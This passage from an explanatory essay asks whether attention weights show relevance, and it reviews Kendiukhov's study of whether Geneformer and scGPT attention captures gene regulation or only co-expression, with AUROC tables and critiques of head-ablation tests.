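All the models in this line of work generate text, so they have no class label, and their attention is spread over hundreds of heads. ICR uses the attention computed before the model generates an answer. The good results therefore don't show that a pathology classifier trained on a few hundred slides ranks its patches well. The BEIR tests also measure relevance by people's judgements of the documents, not by deleting documents to see which ones the model used.

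One lesson that does carry over is that a control can measure the attention that has nothing to do with the question. A classifier has no query to replace with "N/A", but one could train the same classifier on shuffled labels and see which items still receive high weights. If patches at the edge of the tissue rank high in both classifiers, their position in the real ranking is weak evidence that they are related to disease.

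The passage results also support the idea that attention is most useful when the training task rewards finding the items the new user wants. Gene models provide a test of the case where the training task does not reward this.

### Reading attention as a map of gene regulation

Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on millions of these measurements, largely by predicting hidden parts of a cell's gene profile from the rest. Each gene is an item and each cell is an example. Researchers have used the attention between two genes as evidence that one regulates the other, meaning that a change in its activity causes a change in the other's.

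Predicting a gene's activity doesn't require knowing what regulates it. Suppose gene C drives genes A and B, accounting for half the variance in each, and the other half is independent. A and B then have a correlation of 0.5. If the measurement of C is missing or unreliable, A helps to predict B, but switching A off would leave B unchanged.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested both models against several reference networks. TRRUST and DoRothEA list known regulators and their targets, and STRING lists interacting proteins. The simplest comparison was with co-expression, the correlation between two genes' activity across cells.

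On brain cells, scGPT and a small version of Geneformer ranked the known regulatory pairs about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.55. But this is weak evidence about attention in particular, because two algorithms designed to find regulation scored only 0.52 and 0.53 on brain cells from the same dataset.

A larger Geneformer did better on K562, a leukaemia cell line. The table shows the AUROC of its attention in four of its 18 layers, numbered from zero.

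| Ranking of gene pairs | Interacting proteins (STRING) | Known regulation (TRRUST) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 0 | 0.640 | 0.558 |
| Attention, layer 8 | 0.530 | 0.631 |
| Attention, layer 13 | 0.574 | 0.708 |
| Attention, layer 15 | 0.525 | 0.750 |
| Co-expression | 0.562 | 0.649 |

Attention in the late layers found known regulatory pairs better than co-expression did. From this table alone, a user might conclude that Geneformer had learned which genes regulate which.

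### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched down

Kendiukhov then used results from experiments that had each reduced the activity of one gene. For each of these genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by attention and checked whether the genes whose activity changed came near the top. The next table gives the AUROC for K562 and for RPE1, a retinal cell line. The attention scores for RPE1 come from layer 15. Those for K562 come from layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen in advance using brain data.

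| Predictor of which genes change | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Co-expression | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of each gene's activity | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene statistics combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |

The three statistics are a gene's average activity, its variance and how often the measurement misses it. Adding attention to them changed the AUROC by −0.0004 in K562 and +0.0001 in RPE1. Attention did better than co-expression in RPE1, but it added almost nothing to the simple statistics. In another K562 experiment, which increased genes' activity instead of reducing it, attention did worse than co-expression (0.55 against 0.65).

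Variance ranks the genes in the same order whichever gene the experimenters turned down, so it can't show which gene regulates which. It scores well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance, much as the middle slices of a head scan are the most likely to show bleeding in any patient. An AUROC of 0.70 for attention is therefore poor evidence of a regulatory map, but 0.88 for variance doesn't make variance a better one. The measured effects also include indirect ones, since turning down one regulator can change the activity of genes further along the chain.

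To separate the two explanations, Kendiukhov matched each gene that changed with five that didn't but had similar statistics. Attention's AUROC fell to 0.609, compared with 0.574 for co-expression, and adding attention to the gene statistics still brought no improvement. Attention weights may still carry some information specific to the gene pair. The 0.609 is an average over separate experiments, while the combined model uses a single coefficient for attention across all of them. If attention weights are higher for some switched-down genes than for others, that model could miss a useful ranking within each experiment.

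### Switching off the heads that look regulatory

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well each one found TRRUST pairs, switched off the best ones and repeated the K562 test. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 did not change the AUROC significantly; it stayed between 0.701 and 0.704. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads that look regulatory matter less than random ones. But removing 50 random heads had no significant effect, so the comparison is unstable.

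Other interventions seemed to confirm the result, but some of them may have been unable to affect the score. Replacing the top heads' weights with equal weights hardly changed the AUROC, and neither did switching off all the heads in layer 14 or the feed-forward steps in layers 13 to 15, which process each gene's vector after attention. However, the starting AUROC of 0.704 comes from attention in layer 13. If the intervention tests also used scores from that layer, nothing after it could have affected them. This would explain why the interventions in later layers left the AUROC unchanged to four decimal places, while switching off the feed-forward step in layer 8 lowered it by 0.005.

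These tests are therefore weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues' intervention on language models, which measured whether the model could still do its task. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the interventions covered only Geneformer and that the study has no positive control, meaning a known regulatory signal that the tests are shown to detect.

Kendiukhov concludes overall that attention mostly reflects co-expression and not a distinct regulatory signal. In the supplement, Kendiukhov states more precisely that attention does contain regulatory information, but simple gene statistics already supply whatever part of it helps predict the experimental results. This second version fits the data better, because co-expression explained only 10% to 18% of the variation in attention within a tissue, and 97% of the association between attention and TRRUST remained after Kendiukhov controlled for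 co-expression.

### How an item can help without being relevant

The two cases differ in whether training discourages the use of items that are irrelevant in the new sense. A reader model that answers "London" because a passage says Ada Lovelace died there will be right about her birthplace. But many people die far from where they were born, so the same shortcut gives wrong answers to other questions, and training corrects it. A gene model that predicts gene B from gene A is right as often as their correlation allows. Training doesn't discourage this, because the data record cells as they are, not what happens when someone switches A off. LinkedIn's attention credit has the same weakness, since an email can predict a purchase without causing it.

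Redundancy causes the opposite error, in which a relevant item receives little weight. If five passages state the same fact, a reader needs only one of them and may give the others little weight. This hardly matters when the goal is to answer a question, and Izacard and Grave's test with ten passages would not detect it, but it matters a great deal to someone collecting every study of a drug. A gene model can likewise give little attention to a true regulator if other genes already reveal its effect.

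An item's relevance can also depend on context. One MuSiQue question asks for the spouse of an antislavery speaker who published a newspaper. The passage that identifies the speaker as Frederick Douglass doesn't contain the answer, but it is needed to connect the passage about his wife, Helen Pitts Douglass, to the question. ICR gave his name a high score in both passages. Context helps here because the model's input includes the question and both passages when it assigns attention.

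A gene may regulate another in only one type of cell, so averaging attention over many cells can hide that context. Kendiukhov therefore grouped similar cells and scored gene pairs within each group before combining the results. On brain cells, this raised the AUROC for TRRUST pairs from 0.529 to 0.590 in layer 8 of the larger Geneformer, but it did not improve layer 13, which already had the highest AUROC at 0.694.

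Grouping cells can't separate correlation from regulation, because A and B may rise and fall together even within a single cell type. Kendiukhov suggests also training the models on experiments like the ones above. A model that relied on A to predict B would then make errors whenever an experiment switched A off and B stayed the same.
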